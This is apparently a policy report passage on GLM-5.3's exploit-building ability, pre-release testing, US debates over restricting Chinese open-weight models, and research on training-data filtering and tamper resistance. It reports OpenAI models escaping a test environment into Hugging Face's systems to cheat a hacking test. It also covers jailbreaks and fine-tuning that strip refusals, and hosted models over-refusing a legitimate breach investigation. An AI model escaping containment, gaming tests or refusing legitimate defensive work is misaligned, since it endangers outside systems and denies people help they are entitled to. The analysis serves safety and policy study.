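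GLM-5.3 has 753 billion weights, which take up about 750 gigabytes at one byte each, so the full model needs a large server. But the *GLM-5.3* page on Hugging Face has listed 37 quantised versions, which need less memory, and three fine-tuned ones. It also showed about 410,000 downloads in one month, though the number of people downloading was surely lower, because one user may download the same file many times.

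### What outside testers found

Several of the tests used ExploitBench, which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It can earn up to 16 points per flaw. The highest level is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

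On 17 September, CAISI published its assessment, including its estimate of a four-month lag. In CAISI's ExploitBench tests, GLM-5.3 scored about 9.8 out of 16, counting the best of three attempts at each flaw.

To estimate how far a model lags behind American models, CAISI combines its results from several tests into one score and checks when American models reached the same score. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the scale, on which 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task would have a 91% chance if it gained 400 points.

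Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model from April, produced 56. A difference of six in 410 could easily be due to chance. If the two models are about equal, an ability that Anthropic had thought too dangerous for general release became freely available within five months, which fits CAISI's estimate of the lag.

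Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but CAISI's results support Anthropic's findings about GLM-5.3's hacking ability. Less independent evidence supports Anthropic's finding that simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's safeguards and failed against Claude's. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that GLM-5.3's abilities can help defenders.

In October, the security company Irregular published results from a test of longer attacks. It gave the officially released weights 13 scenarios based on real incidents. Each required the model to choose a route through a simulated network, carry out steps that depended on one another and recover from failures. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once. Irregular had not seen an open-weight model do better. AsiaOne reported that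 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate assessment, though the two sets of scenarios were not identical.

Japan's AI Safety Institute, a government body, ran ExploitBench with one attempt at each of 41 flaws. In the results, published on 30 October, GLM-5.3 averaged 8.34 points, compared with 5.22 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution on seven of the flaws. The whole run cost an estimated $679, or about $17 per flaw, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), a Japanese news report.

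These results don't show that GLM-5.3 can break into an ordinary person's browser. The Japanese institute tested V8 by itself, without Chrome's other defences, and the flaws were already public. Irregular's networks were simulated.

### The test of Kimi K3 before its release

CAISI and AISI's joint assessment of Moonshot's Kimi K3 was less alarming. It came out on 23 July, four days before Moonshot planned to publish the weights. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the strongest closed models did so on about half the flaws. In the simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models and 11 for GLM-5.2.

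UK AISI / CAISI gave Kimi K3 an ExploitBench score of 32%, up from 24% for GLM-5.2. A little over a month after Kimi K3's assessment, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which scored between 52% and 61%, depending on the tester and the number of attempts. An estimate of the danger of open-weight models based on Kimi K3 would have been badly out of date by the end of August.

The Kimi K3 assessment also shows that governments can test an open-weight model before its release, at least when the developer gives them access. The two institutes called their results preliminary and ran only some of their tests, because of how the model was hosted. Neither had the power to stop Moonshot from publishing the model.

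### Why the safeguards let the testers through

CAISI's July tests of GLM-5.2 help explain why Z.ai's refusal training did so little. CAISI wrote 30 requests, each with an openly malicious purpose such as sabotage. The model refused most of them, even when the testers added publicly known jailbreaks. But it never refused any of ten ExploitBench tasks, which were requests for working exploits with no mention of a crime.

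Building an exploit looks much the same whether the person asking is a criminal or a security tester. A model that relies on the wording of the request will help anyone who doesn't mention a harmful purpose, but refusing all such work would make it useless to many defenders. The Next Web reported that the nonprofit SaferAI found both problems. GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the test.

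CAISI noted that these results covered misuse through prompts alone, without any attempt to remove the refusals from the weights.

### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of the company's test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. The models were trying to cheat on a hacking test, and OpenAI had switched off their safeguards to measure their full ability. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) describes Hugging Face's attempt to investigate.

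Hugging Face wanted an AI model to analyse the break-in, which meant sending it real attack commands and exploit code. The leading hosted models refused to help because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then ran GLM-5.2 on its own hardware, so none of its sensitive data had to leave its machines, and gave the model a log of more than 17,000 actions. The model helped the company reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruders had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. The company said this took hours, when such work would usually take days.

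This is Hugging Face's own account, and the company depends on people sharing open models, but it is still a good example of a safeguard hindering a victim. Hosted providers could reduce the problem by verifying security teams' identities in advance. That would not help a hospital that had never thought to apply for verification, and some victims would still not want to send the evidence to an outside company.

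The Hugging Face case is weaker support for publishing GLM-5.3. Hugging Face needed a model that would read malicious code and sort through a long log, and GLM-5.2 could already do that. It did not need one that could build more powerful exploits. Some defenders need that ability, for example to find out which of a thousand flaws are urgent. Z.ai argued that small security teams and open-source developers should have it too, and that a few closed-model companies should not control who gets it.

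### Who could have required testing first

China's government has the most direct power over Z.ai. Its AI rules deal more with political content and social stability than with catastrophic hacking or biological misuse, as Stanford's Graham Webster told The Next Web. Z.ai had not published a safety framework for GLM-5.2, that is, a document stating which dangers it tests for and what it would do about them.

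The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring tests of a model like GLM-5.3. It covers companies outside Europe that offer general-purpose models there, including as a download. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's documentation requirements unless their model poses a "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the short-lived US export rule of 2025. The European Commission can also designate a model as a systemic risk for other reasons, such as its abilities.

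The developer of such a model must test it, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties took effect for new models in August 2025, but the Commission gained its enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, 26 days before Z.ai published the weights. The Commission can now demand documents, test a model itself and require a developer to restrict or withdraw it.

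The Commission can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, so the limit for a company of that size would be €15 million. That is large compared with its revenue but not with its market value, which CAISI put at $65 billion in July.

It is unclear whether GLM-5.3 falls under these duties, because the model card does not give the number of operations used in training. Even if it does, the Act lets the developer run the tests, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and publish without the Commission's approval. The Commission can review that decision later, but an order to withdraw GLM-5.3 would then only make Z.ai take down its own download and would not remove copies that others already had.

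California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report about each new model of this kind by the time they release it, whether or not the weights are open. Only those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. Z.ai's revenue was well below that. The law would matter more for Meta, whose revenue is far above the threshold. But the law sets no standard that models must meet, and state officials cannot use it to hold back a release. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have banned the release of a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

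At the federal level, the Trump administration set up a voluntary safety review for advanced models in 2026, but as of August it reportedly covered only closed ones. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, attributes the exclusion partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a group of smaller technology companies, which had been fighting proposals to restrict Chinese open models. MacCarthy agrees that banning open models in general would be a terrible idea but does not see why that should exempt them from review.

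He uses Meta as an example. During a hacking test, its hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a mistake by the testing company, Irregular, and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. Under the reported rules, publishing them would exempt the newer model from the review, even though it would also make any mistake permanent.

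Reviewing an open model is useful even if criminals will remove its safeguards, because a review can measure what the model is able to do without them. CAISI already switches off the outer safeguards of American models when it measures their hacking ability. MacCarthy responds to the usual objection, that testing removable safeguards is pointless, by pointing out that people can also strip safeguards from closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. This is a weaker answer, because a provider that offers fine-tuning can watch for misuse and stop it.

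### What a test before release can secure

A test before release can give the developer, or a government with the power to delay publication, a reason to wait while waiting still helps. The result should matter most when a model is much more capable than those people can already download. By that standard, there was little reason to hold back Kimi K3 over its exploit-building ability, which was only modestly better than GLM-5.2's, but GLM-5.3 was a much larger jump. If its publication had depended on the tests that appeared in September, a cautious regulator could have asked for several more months for defenders to repair the flaws that closed models were already finding.

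A low score is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. When Japan's AI Safety Institute first tested GLM-5.3, the model scored only 0.61 out of 16, well below its predecessor. The testers found from the records that the model had never submitted anything for grading on 32 of the 41 flaws. They changed three settings in the test software, mostly to do with how it handled the model's earlier reasoning, and the score rose to 8.34. They could not tell which changes were responsible. If this had been the only test before release and nobody had questioned the result, GLM-5.3 would have passed easily.

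Scores can also be too high if a model remembers the code it is tested on. In a separate test, Irregular planted flaws in open-source software and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. The model's memory of the original code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that the company examined, Pogorelec reports. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular told it not to. A model that relies on memory might do worse on a company's private software, which it has never seen. The Japanese institute could not rule out that the model had seen the 41 flaws in its test, or published exploits for them, during training.

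AISI's advice to fine-tune a model for harm before its release is hard to follow if the developer gives testers only a hosted version. Even with the weights, testers cannot try everything that hundreds of thousands of users will try over the following years. Testing a model's hacking ability is also risky, as the accidents involving OpenAI's and Meta's models showed.

Test results go out of date quickly. On 2 October, the Japanese institute reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. It had tested GLM-5.2, but GLM-5.3 had already been public for five weeks. The institute corrected its assessment at the end of the month. A law that relied on a comparison with existing open-weight models would need to require a new comparison for every release.

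The most basic limit of a testing duty is that it restrains only developers who obey it. An article in Lawfare calls keeping dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to focus on improving cybersecurity. That goes too far if it means giving up on tests. Moonshot let two Western governments test Kimi K3 before publication, and Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 though no law clearly required it to. Developers who want foreign customers have some reason to cooperate. But two weeks is a short time to repair software that hospitals and small companies often leave unpatched for months.

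Tests that come too late to affect the release can still help defenders. Japan's institute suggests that companies use the results to decide which flaws to patch first. Existing rankings show how severe a flaw is or whether criminals have already used it, but not whether a model that anyone can download can exploit it. The institute has not yet checked whether adding this information leads to better decisions, 日本時事新聞 reports, and it warns companies not to postpone a patch just because a model failed to exploit the flaw in a test.

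## Proposals in 2026 to restrict Chinese open-weight models

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in mid-July 2026 and promised to publish the weights on 27 July. Uren reported that three independent rankings placed it first, second and third, though Moonshot said K3 still trailed the strongest closed models. Before the weights were released, senior US officials threatened to punish the company. For the rest of the year, politicians, companies and campaigners argued over how far the government should go to keep Americans from obtaining Chinese weights.

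### The accusations against Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, head of the White House's science and technology office, accused Moonshot of building a platform to distil American models on a large scale. He alleged that it had targeted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's register of foreign organisations that Americans may not supply without a licence. A White House official said that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House: Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3*).

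Chinese companies do distill American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' answers, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). It is less clear how much distillation contributed to Kimi K3. Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI, did not think it could explain away the model's performance. His opinion carries some weight because Chinese laboratories are accused of copying OpenAI's models.

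Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on schedule. According to Feng (2026), in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*, the model has 2.8 trillion weights, which made it the largest open-weight model so far, and developers anywhere could copy, modify and share it. It is almost four times the size of GLM-5.3, so very few people can run it at home.

### What Washington and Beijing did next

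By June, an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List. The administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The Edge Singapore reported that the House committee on China had also urged Commerce to consider listing Moonshot. Commerce does not appear to have listed Moonshot by early December, more than four months after Bessent's threat.

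Adding Moonshot to the Entity List would probably not have stopped American companies from using its models without a licence, although SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) described a listing as effectively doing so. A typical listing requires a licence to send the company anything covered by the Export Administration Regulations, and officials normally refuse, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). Someone who downloads free weights sends the company nothing. The Commerce Department listed Z.ai, under its other name, Zhipu, in January 2025. Eighteen months later, the American company Hugging Face used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in at the company.

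Treasury sanctions could go further, because they can bar Americans from almost any dealings with a company. But it is unclear how they would apply to a free file that someone already has, and sanctions law protects some informational materials.

The government did more to restrict what Chinese developers need for their next models. In September, three US security agencies publicly accused six Chinese developers of industrial-scale distillation. In November, alongside its new licence rule for overseas computing power, the Commerce Department added seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its export blacklist because they might divert advanced chips. One was an Alibaba subsidiary, according to *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article.

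Early signs suggest that this approach slows developers down. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November but missed the date, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The new computing rule could delay it until 2027. Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of six months, if it loses all its overseas computing. These details come from unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), and the companies have some interest in making the rules look harmful. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.4, on 23 November and says a new design lets it match models about three or four times its size.

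China's government also had doubts about open release. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), a brief from the Washington think tank FDD, cites a 7 July Reuters report that Beijing was considering export controls on Chinese models. Ten days later, President Xi Jinping called in a speech for more "open source and openness", but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, took this as a sign that Beijing had not decided how to balance these aims, though he has no doubt that it could stop a release if it wanted to.

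Webster thinks Beijing is more likely to act over cyberattacks on Chinese interests than over dissidents, whom it already watches closely online. Open release also benefits China by winning foreign users and goodwill, and it suits companies that have too few chips to serve many customers themselves. American chip controls may therefore give Chinese developers another reason to publish their weights.

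Beijing let Z.ai publish GLM-5.3 at the end of August, although the company had warned about the model's hacking ability. As late as 20 November, two House committee chairmen said only that Beijing had "reportedly considered" limiting foreign access to its best models.

### Trade, security and misuse

People who want to restrict Chinese models often have different aims. Kratsios and Bessent were mainly concerned with trade, and wanted to stop Chinese companies from copying American research and undercutting the companies that paid for it. Others worry about national security, for instance that a model made under Chinese law could write flawed code for an American power company. Preventing misuse is a separate aim, because a criminal can use a capable open-weight model from any country to attack a hospital.

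A model can raise one of these concerns without the others. A Chinese model that summarises Airbnb complaints takes business from American developers but does not help hackers. An American open-weight model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 would help a criminal just as much, but a rule that covered only Chinese models would not apply to it.

### The case against a general ban

More than 270 companies and organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter that Microsoft published on 24 July. The signatories included Google, Meta, Nvidia, Hugging Face and OpenAI, but not Anthropic. The letter does not mention China, though it appeared two days after Kratsios's accusation.

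The signatories argue that open weights increase competition and give companies control over their models and data. They accept that a release can't be undone but think concentrating AI in a few closed models is dangerous too, because a breach or hidden fault at one provider would affect everyone who relied on it. They defend distillation as an ordinary technique and want targeted laws against unlawful copying.

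This is a good argument for open-weight models, but a weaker one for Chinese models in particular. If American developers published equally good ones, companies could get most of the same benefits from them, but at the moment they mostly can't. Many of the signatories also have money at stake, because they sell chips, rent servers or build products on cheap models.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that his company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous abilities "a public good", SiliconANGLE reported. He preferred controlling exports of powerful chips, preventing industrial-scale distillation and requiring safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed. Nvidia also opposed a blanket ban and urged regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. The two companies' interests differ sharply on chip controls, which would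 protect Anthropic from competitors but reduce Nvidia's customer base.

Alex Gladstein, who trains activists for the Human Rights Foundation, makes the civil liberties case for open-weight models in the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*. He imagines a dissident planning a protest overnight with AI. If she uses a hosted model, her government may demand her questions from the provider. She may also be unable to sign up, since many people under authoritarian governments have no bank card that an American company will accept. A local model avoids both problems, and nobody can switch it off before the protest.

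Gladstein admits that models small enough for a phone are still too weak to be the assistant his activists need. Stronger models require expensive hardware or a rented server, whose owner could be forced to hand over data. His argument is therefore about future models at least as much as current ones. It also counts against any measure that depends on providers seeing what people do, because a provider's logs are as useful to secret police as to a cybercrime unit.

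On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models. It said that businesses in many industries benefited from the models' lower cost (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

### MacCarthy's case for banning dangerous models

MacCarthy opposes a ban on all open models but thinks the government should ban individual models that fail a safety review. Otherwise, he argues, the government could not enforce the review. The usual objection is that bad actors would download a banned model anyway while law-abiding companies went without it. MacCarthy compares this to saying that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. Governments ban guns and child abuse images even though some people break those laws.

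He would enforce the ban at hosting sites such as Hugging Face and at cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, all of which are subject to US law. A banned model would then be available only in the sort of places where people trade stolen credit cards, and most businesses would avoid it.

MacCarthy is right that a ban can matter even if some people get around it, as the orders against DVD-copying software showed. His argument is also stronger for a model like Kimi K3 than it was for LLaMA, because most people who want to run Kimi K3 have to rent large servers. But he overstates the case when he writes that bad actors would have to use these American services, because they could download the weights from a Chinese site or from one another, and run a smaller model on their own machine.

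He accepts that servers and customers outside US jurisdiction are a problem. He proposes cooperating with China, and suggests making American safety tests a condition of access to the American market to give Beijing an incentive. His ban targets misuse, because it would depend on what a model can do rather than where it comes from. Safe Chinese models would therefore stay legal, which would disappoint people whose main concern is trade.

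### The House report of November

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation. They compared Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American phone companies kept buying because it was cheap and worked, even after Congress warned about it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment.

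The chairmen used three American companies as examples. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, one of which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its coding tool Cursor, on a Moonshot model, and the public learned this only after an independent developer identified it, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

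Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading site for open models. The best American open-weight model placed tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest ranking the committees examined, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

This is convincing evidence that American companies use Chinese models widely and that outsiders often can't tell. There is less evidence that using the models has harmed these companies. The chairmen cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned a politically sensitive topic, which is worrying in a coding tool. The committees also raise the risk of sending customers' data to China, but they accept that Airbnb greatly reduces it by running its models on American servers.

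The comparison with Huawei is also weaker than it looks, because replacing a model doesn't require physical work on phone masts. DoorDash thought that replacing one model, embedded in a larger system, could take six months, but that it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. However, a company may not know which model is inside the software it buys, whereas a phone company at least knows which masts have Huawei equipment on them.

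The chairmen made 12 recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several:

- Start a national effort to build American open-weight models.
- Set a standard for recording where a model comes from, and create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product.
- Bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.
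- Test Chinese models systematically.

These measures are mostly sensible for security and stop well short of a general ban. The House had already advanced some of this agenda separately. In early September, The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) reported on a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) also proposed encouraging American open models, through a legal safe harbour for open weights.

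An American alternative would help with trade and security, since companies would have less reason to choose a Chinese model. It would not reduce misuse, and could increase it if the new models were better at hacking than the ones they replaced.

### Four users and four restrictions

The proposals would affect people very differently. The table compares adding the developer to the Entity List with three possible bans. A procurement ban would cover use in federal work, a hosting ban would cover offering the weights or running them for customers in the United States, and a possession ban would cover having a copy at all. A possession ban would go further than MacCarthy's proposal or any of the recommendations above.

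| User | Entity List entry | Procurement ban | Hosting ban | Possession ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal contractor | May still use the model | Must remove it from federal work | Loses US downloads and cloud services | Must delete it |
| US start-up with a renamed derivative | May still use the model | Loses government business | Loses its cloud service, if the host recognises the model | Must rebuild its product |
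| Hobbyist with a saved copy | No change | No change | Keeps the copy but finds new models harder to get | Commits an offence by keeping it |
| Criminal abroad | No change | No change | Downloads it elsewhere | No change unless his own country has such a ban |

Government contractors are the easiest to control, because they have signed an agreement with the government and want to be paid. The 2018 law against Huawei equipment already makes them declare whether they use it, and a rule on AI models could require a similar declaration. An audit might reveal a false declaration, or an employee might report it, because American law lets people who expose fraud against the government share in the money it recovers.

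Honest mistakes would be more common than fraud. A programmer at the contractor might use Cursor every day without realising that its model began as a Moonshot model. The bill of materials is meant to solve this, but it works only if suppliers fill it in truthfully. Officials would also have to decide which models count as Chinese. It is unclear, for example, whether a Meta model does after DeepSeek has distilled its own model into it.

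Restrictions would also need exceptions, because without them the government could not study the models it was worried about. The chairmen propose a narrow waiver. An earlier bill to keep Chinese AI out of federal agencies included exceptions for research and counterterrorism, according to SecurityWeek's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Block Chinese AI From Federal Agencies*.

A start-up that sells a renamed derivative of a Chinese model has not paid the developer or signed a contract with it, so an investigator would have no transaction to find. Airbnb and DoorDash also told the committees that they had no commercial agreement with a Chinese developer. A hosting ban could seriously harm the start-up if it rents its servers from an American cloud company. But the cloud company would have to recognise the model, and a search for the original file would miss a derivative.

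Someone with both sets of weights could often see the resemblance by comparing them, since fine-tuning tends to change most weights only slightly. An outsider with access only to the finished product has to rely on clues in how it behaves. Former employees, technical papers and competitors would probably expose more start-ups than any inspection. Once exposed, a start-up could lose customers and investors, so it would usually comply. A hosting ban could therefore increase American developers' sales considerably, at the expense of companies that chose the cheaper model for harmless work.

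A hobbyist who saved a small Qwen model last year would not notice most of these rules, because the model runs on her own computer without needing to contact Alibaba. A hosting ban would make the next version harder to get, but not very hard, since somebody abroad would offer it.

Only a possession ban would affect a copy someone already has, and the government would have great difficulty enforcing it. Download records from Hugging Face might identify that person, but they would also identify a huge number of others and would miss anyone who got the file from a friend. Otherwise, the police would find the copy only if its owner talked about it online or they searched the owner's computer for some other reason. The government would end up prosecuting a few unlucky people and leaving almost everyone else alone. Even without the First Amendment problems, the ban would not be worth enforcing,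 because hardly any of these people threaten anyone's trade or security.

Restrictions on open weights would least affect criminals abroad, though many people cite those criminals as the reason for restrictions. The chairmen mention a series of break-ins at South Korean banks in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. No American rule on contractors or start-ups would have hindered the attacker, and a ban on American hosting might have caused a delay of a few hours.

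Investigators would normally learn which model a hacker used only after an attack, from traces on the victim's network or from the hacker's computer if police seized it. By then the model would hardly matter, because breaking into a bank is already a crime. Existing law can sometimes reach people overseas. Uren reports that Finland detained an alleged member of the Scattered Spider hacking group in April and sent him to the United States in June. A possession charge might add to a hacker's sentence, but it would be unlikely to prevent the attack.

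Beijing could do more about this user than Washington could, because it can stop Chinese companies from publishing the weights of future models, though he could still use Kimi K3. Beijing would probably impose such a ban to protect Chinese banks rather than American ones, but the next model would be just as hard for a criminal to get whatever the motive.

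## Safeguards built into the weights

A criminal abroad can ignore an American ban, but he still has to work with the weights the developer published. If those weights were of little use for an attack even after tampering, every copy would have that protection. Refusal training falls well short of this, since simple techniques usually got past the refusals in GLM-5.3. Some researchers therefore try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model from the start.

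### Refusals and missing knowledge

Developers train a language model in two stages. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. Nearly all of its knowledge comes from this stage, including whatever the text contains about viruses or malware. Developers then fine-tune the model to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. Fine-tuning uses far less data and adds little knowledge. It mostly affects which abilities the model uses and when.

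A model that refuses to explain something dangerous may still have the explanation stored in its weights, in which case further training only has to remove its tendency to refuse. If the model never learned the explanation, an attacker has to teach it and needs suitable training material.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily tampering weakens a model's habit of refusing harmful requests. The researchers tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models and searched for the settings that did the most damage. A grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0, for a refusal, to 1, for specific and convincing help. Tampered models counted only if they kept at least 90% of their score on a general knowledge test, because a model that has lost its abilities is of little use to a criminal even if it never refuses. Under the worst attack, every model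 scored above 0.74. Most of the models were small, with 8 billion weights or fewer, but in a shorter test two models with 32 and 70 billion weights were at least as easy to tamper with.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether leaving knowledge out of a model is a more durable safeguard. A team from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). The models differed mainly in which documents the team had removed from the training data.

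To build the filter, the team had an existing language model list key terms from 24,453 documents on biology with possible weapons uses. A program then flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. The strong version removed all flagged documents, which made up 8.4% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.4% in a shorter final phase. In the weaker version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents from the final phase and kept the harmless ones, which lowered the share removed from that phase to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

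The team measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects close to weapons work but fairly harmless. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on the original set, so the team removed the questions that models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. They did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

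The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed, in 10,000 weight updates. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much of this retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles restored none of the knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a leading alternative that tries to scramble a finished model's processing of harmful topics.

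But the filter failed when the information was in the prompt. The team produced 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who supplied the abstract and also retrained the model.

This is a serious gap, because many models can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right paper to give a model could also read it without the model's help. That is only partly reassuring, because language models are good at explaining difficult papers to beginners. But a model that knows no virology may be as bad as a human novice at finding the right papers and combining them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*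 (2026) that they knew of no direct test of this in large models.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by adding false biology to the training text. This gave no clear benefit over filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' scores on the weapons-related questions.

### What it costs to put the knowledge back

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, calculated that one 10,000-step retraining run in *Deep Ignorance* cost around $50. They treat 10,000 steps as roughly what an attacker would need to reverse the filter, whereas O'Brien and colleagues present the same number as a record for resistance. Both descriptions are fair, because the filter is much harder to undo than any earlier safeguard but undoing it still costs less than $100.

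Getting the right text may be the harder part for an attacker. O'Brien and colleagues note that WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to create, even though they cover relatively harmless material. An attacker would need dangerous instructions, and someone who already has those needs the model less.

Maiwald and colleagues experimented with protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of sentences. Biologists usually publish the weights of such models, and some developers leave viral proteins out of the training data as a safeguard. The team did the same for models with between 8 million and 3 billion weights. The two largest became clearly worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, while their predictions for other proteins hardly changed. Retraining on the removed sequences restored almost all the lost performance and cost about $80 in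 the most expensive case. Those sequences come from a public database, so this filter would not delay a competent biologist for long.

There is some evidence that filtering works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed medical text, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, from the training data of models with up to 1.8 billion weights. For some models they removed whole documents, and for others only the medical words and phrases. When they removed only words and phrases, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did, was equivalent to cutting computing power by a factor of only about thirty.

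The method of filtering also affected how well the models resisted retraining. When the filter had removed only parts of documents, restoring the medical knowledge took 13 times as much text as reversing a leading method for removing knowledge after training, compared with 1.5 times as much when it had removed whole documents. Even the largest of these models was far smaller than GLM-5.3, and Rathi and Radford warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few passages the filter misses.

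### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering has to happen before pretraining, so a developer may discover a mistake only after paying for the whole model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes experiments with filtering as expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. A method that worked on a finished model would be much more convenient.

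Researchers have mainly tried unlearning and tamper-resistant training. Unlearning is meant to remove chosen knowledge and leave the rest intact. Tamper-resistant training is meant to make later harmful training fail, or at least take a lot of resources. It often involves simulating attacks and adjusting the model to resist them.

Developers often report that their defences withstand retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of steps or examples. Casper and colleagues report that the best defences lasted only several hundred steps when outsiders attacked them. The more durable methods tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

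Other papers from 2026 give little reason to think this has changed. *TamperBench* tested seven tamper-resistance methods on three models, and none withstood full-strength attacks while keeping the model useful. One of the better-known methods, TAR, lowered the worst harmfulness score of a Llama model from 0.88 to about 0.76, but it also cut the model's score on the general knowledge test from about 45% to 18% before any attack.

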